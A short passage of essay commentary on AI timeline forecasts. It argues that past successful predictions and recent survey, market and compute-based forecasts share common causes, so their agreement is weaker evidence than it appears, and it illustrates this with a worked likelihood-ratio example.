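Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg, Schmidhuber and Sutton all look better because neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computing worked. Their claims were hardly five independent tests. Legg took much of his argument from Kurzweil, and all five would have looked worse if chips had stopped improving in 2005 or the internet had not supplied so much text.

Suppose each success, taken alone, counts six to one in favour of the people who trusted computing power. Five independent successes would then count 6⁵, or 7,776, to one in their favour, but if all five depended on the same event, the ratio would stay at six to one. The true figure is somewhere in between, probably much nearer the lower end, and allowing for the forgotten forecasters who were wrong would lower it further.

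The same caution applies to the latest evidence. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates, but their agreement is probably a weaker signal than Sarma and colleagues think, because the people behind these forecasts read the same news and watched the same models improve. Todd's benchmarks probably rose so fast together largely because developers had learned to train models with checkable rewards, so the forecasters may all have made the same mistake. Most of the methods in the AI Futures update also draw on evidence from Anthropic, so most of their dates will be too early if AI speeds up research there less than METR estimated.
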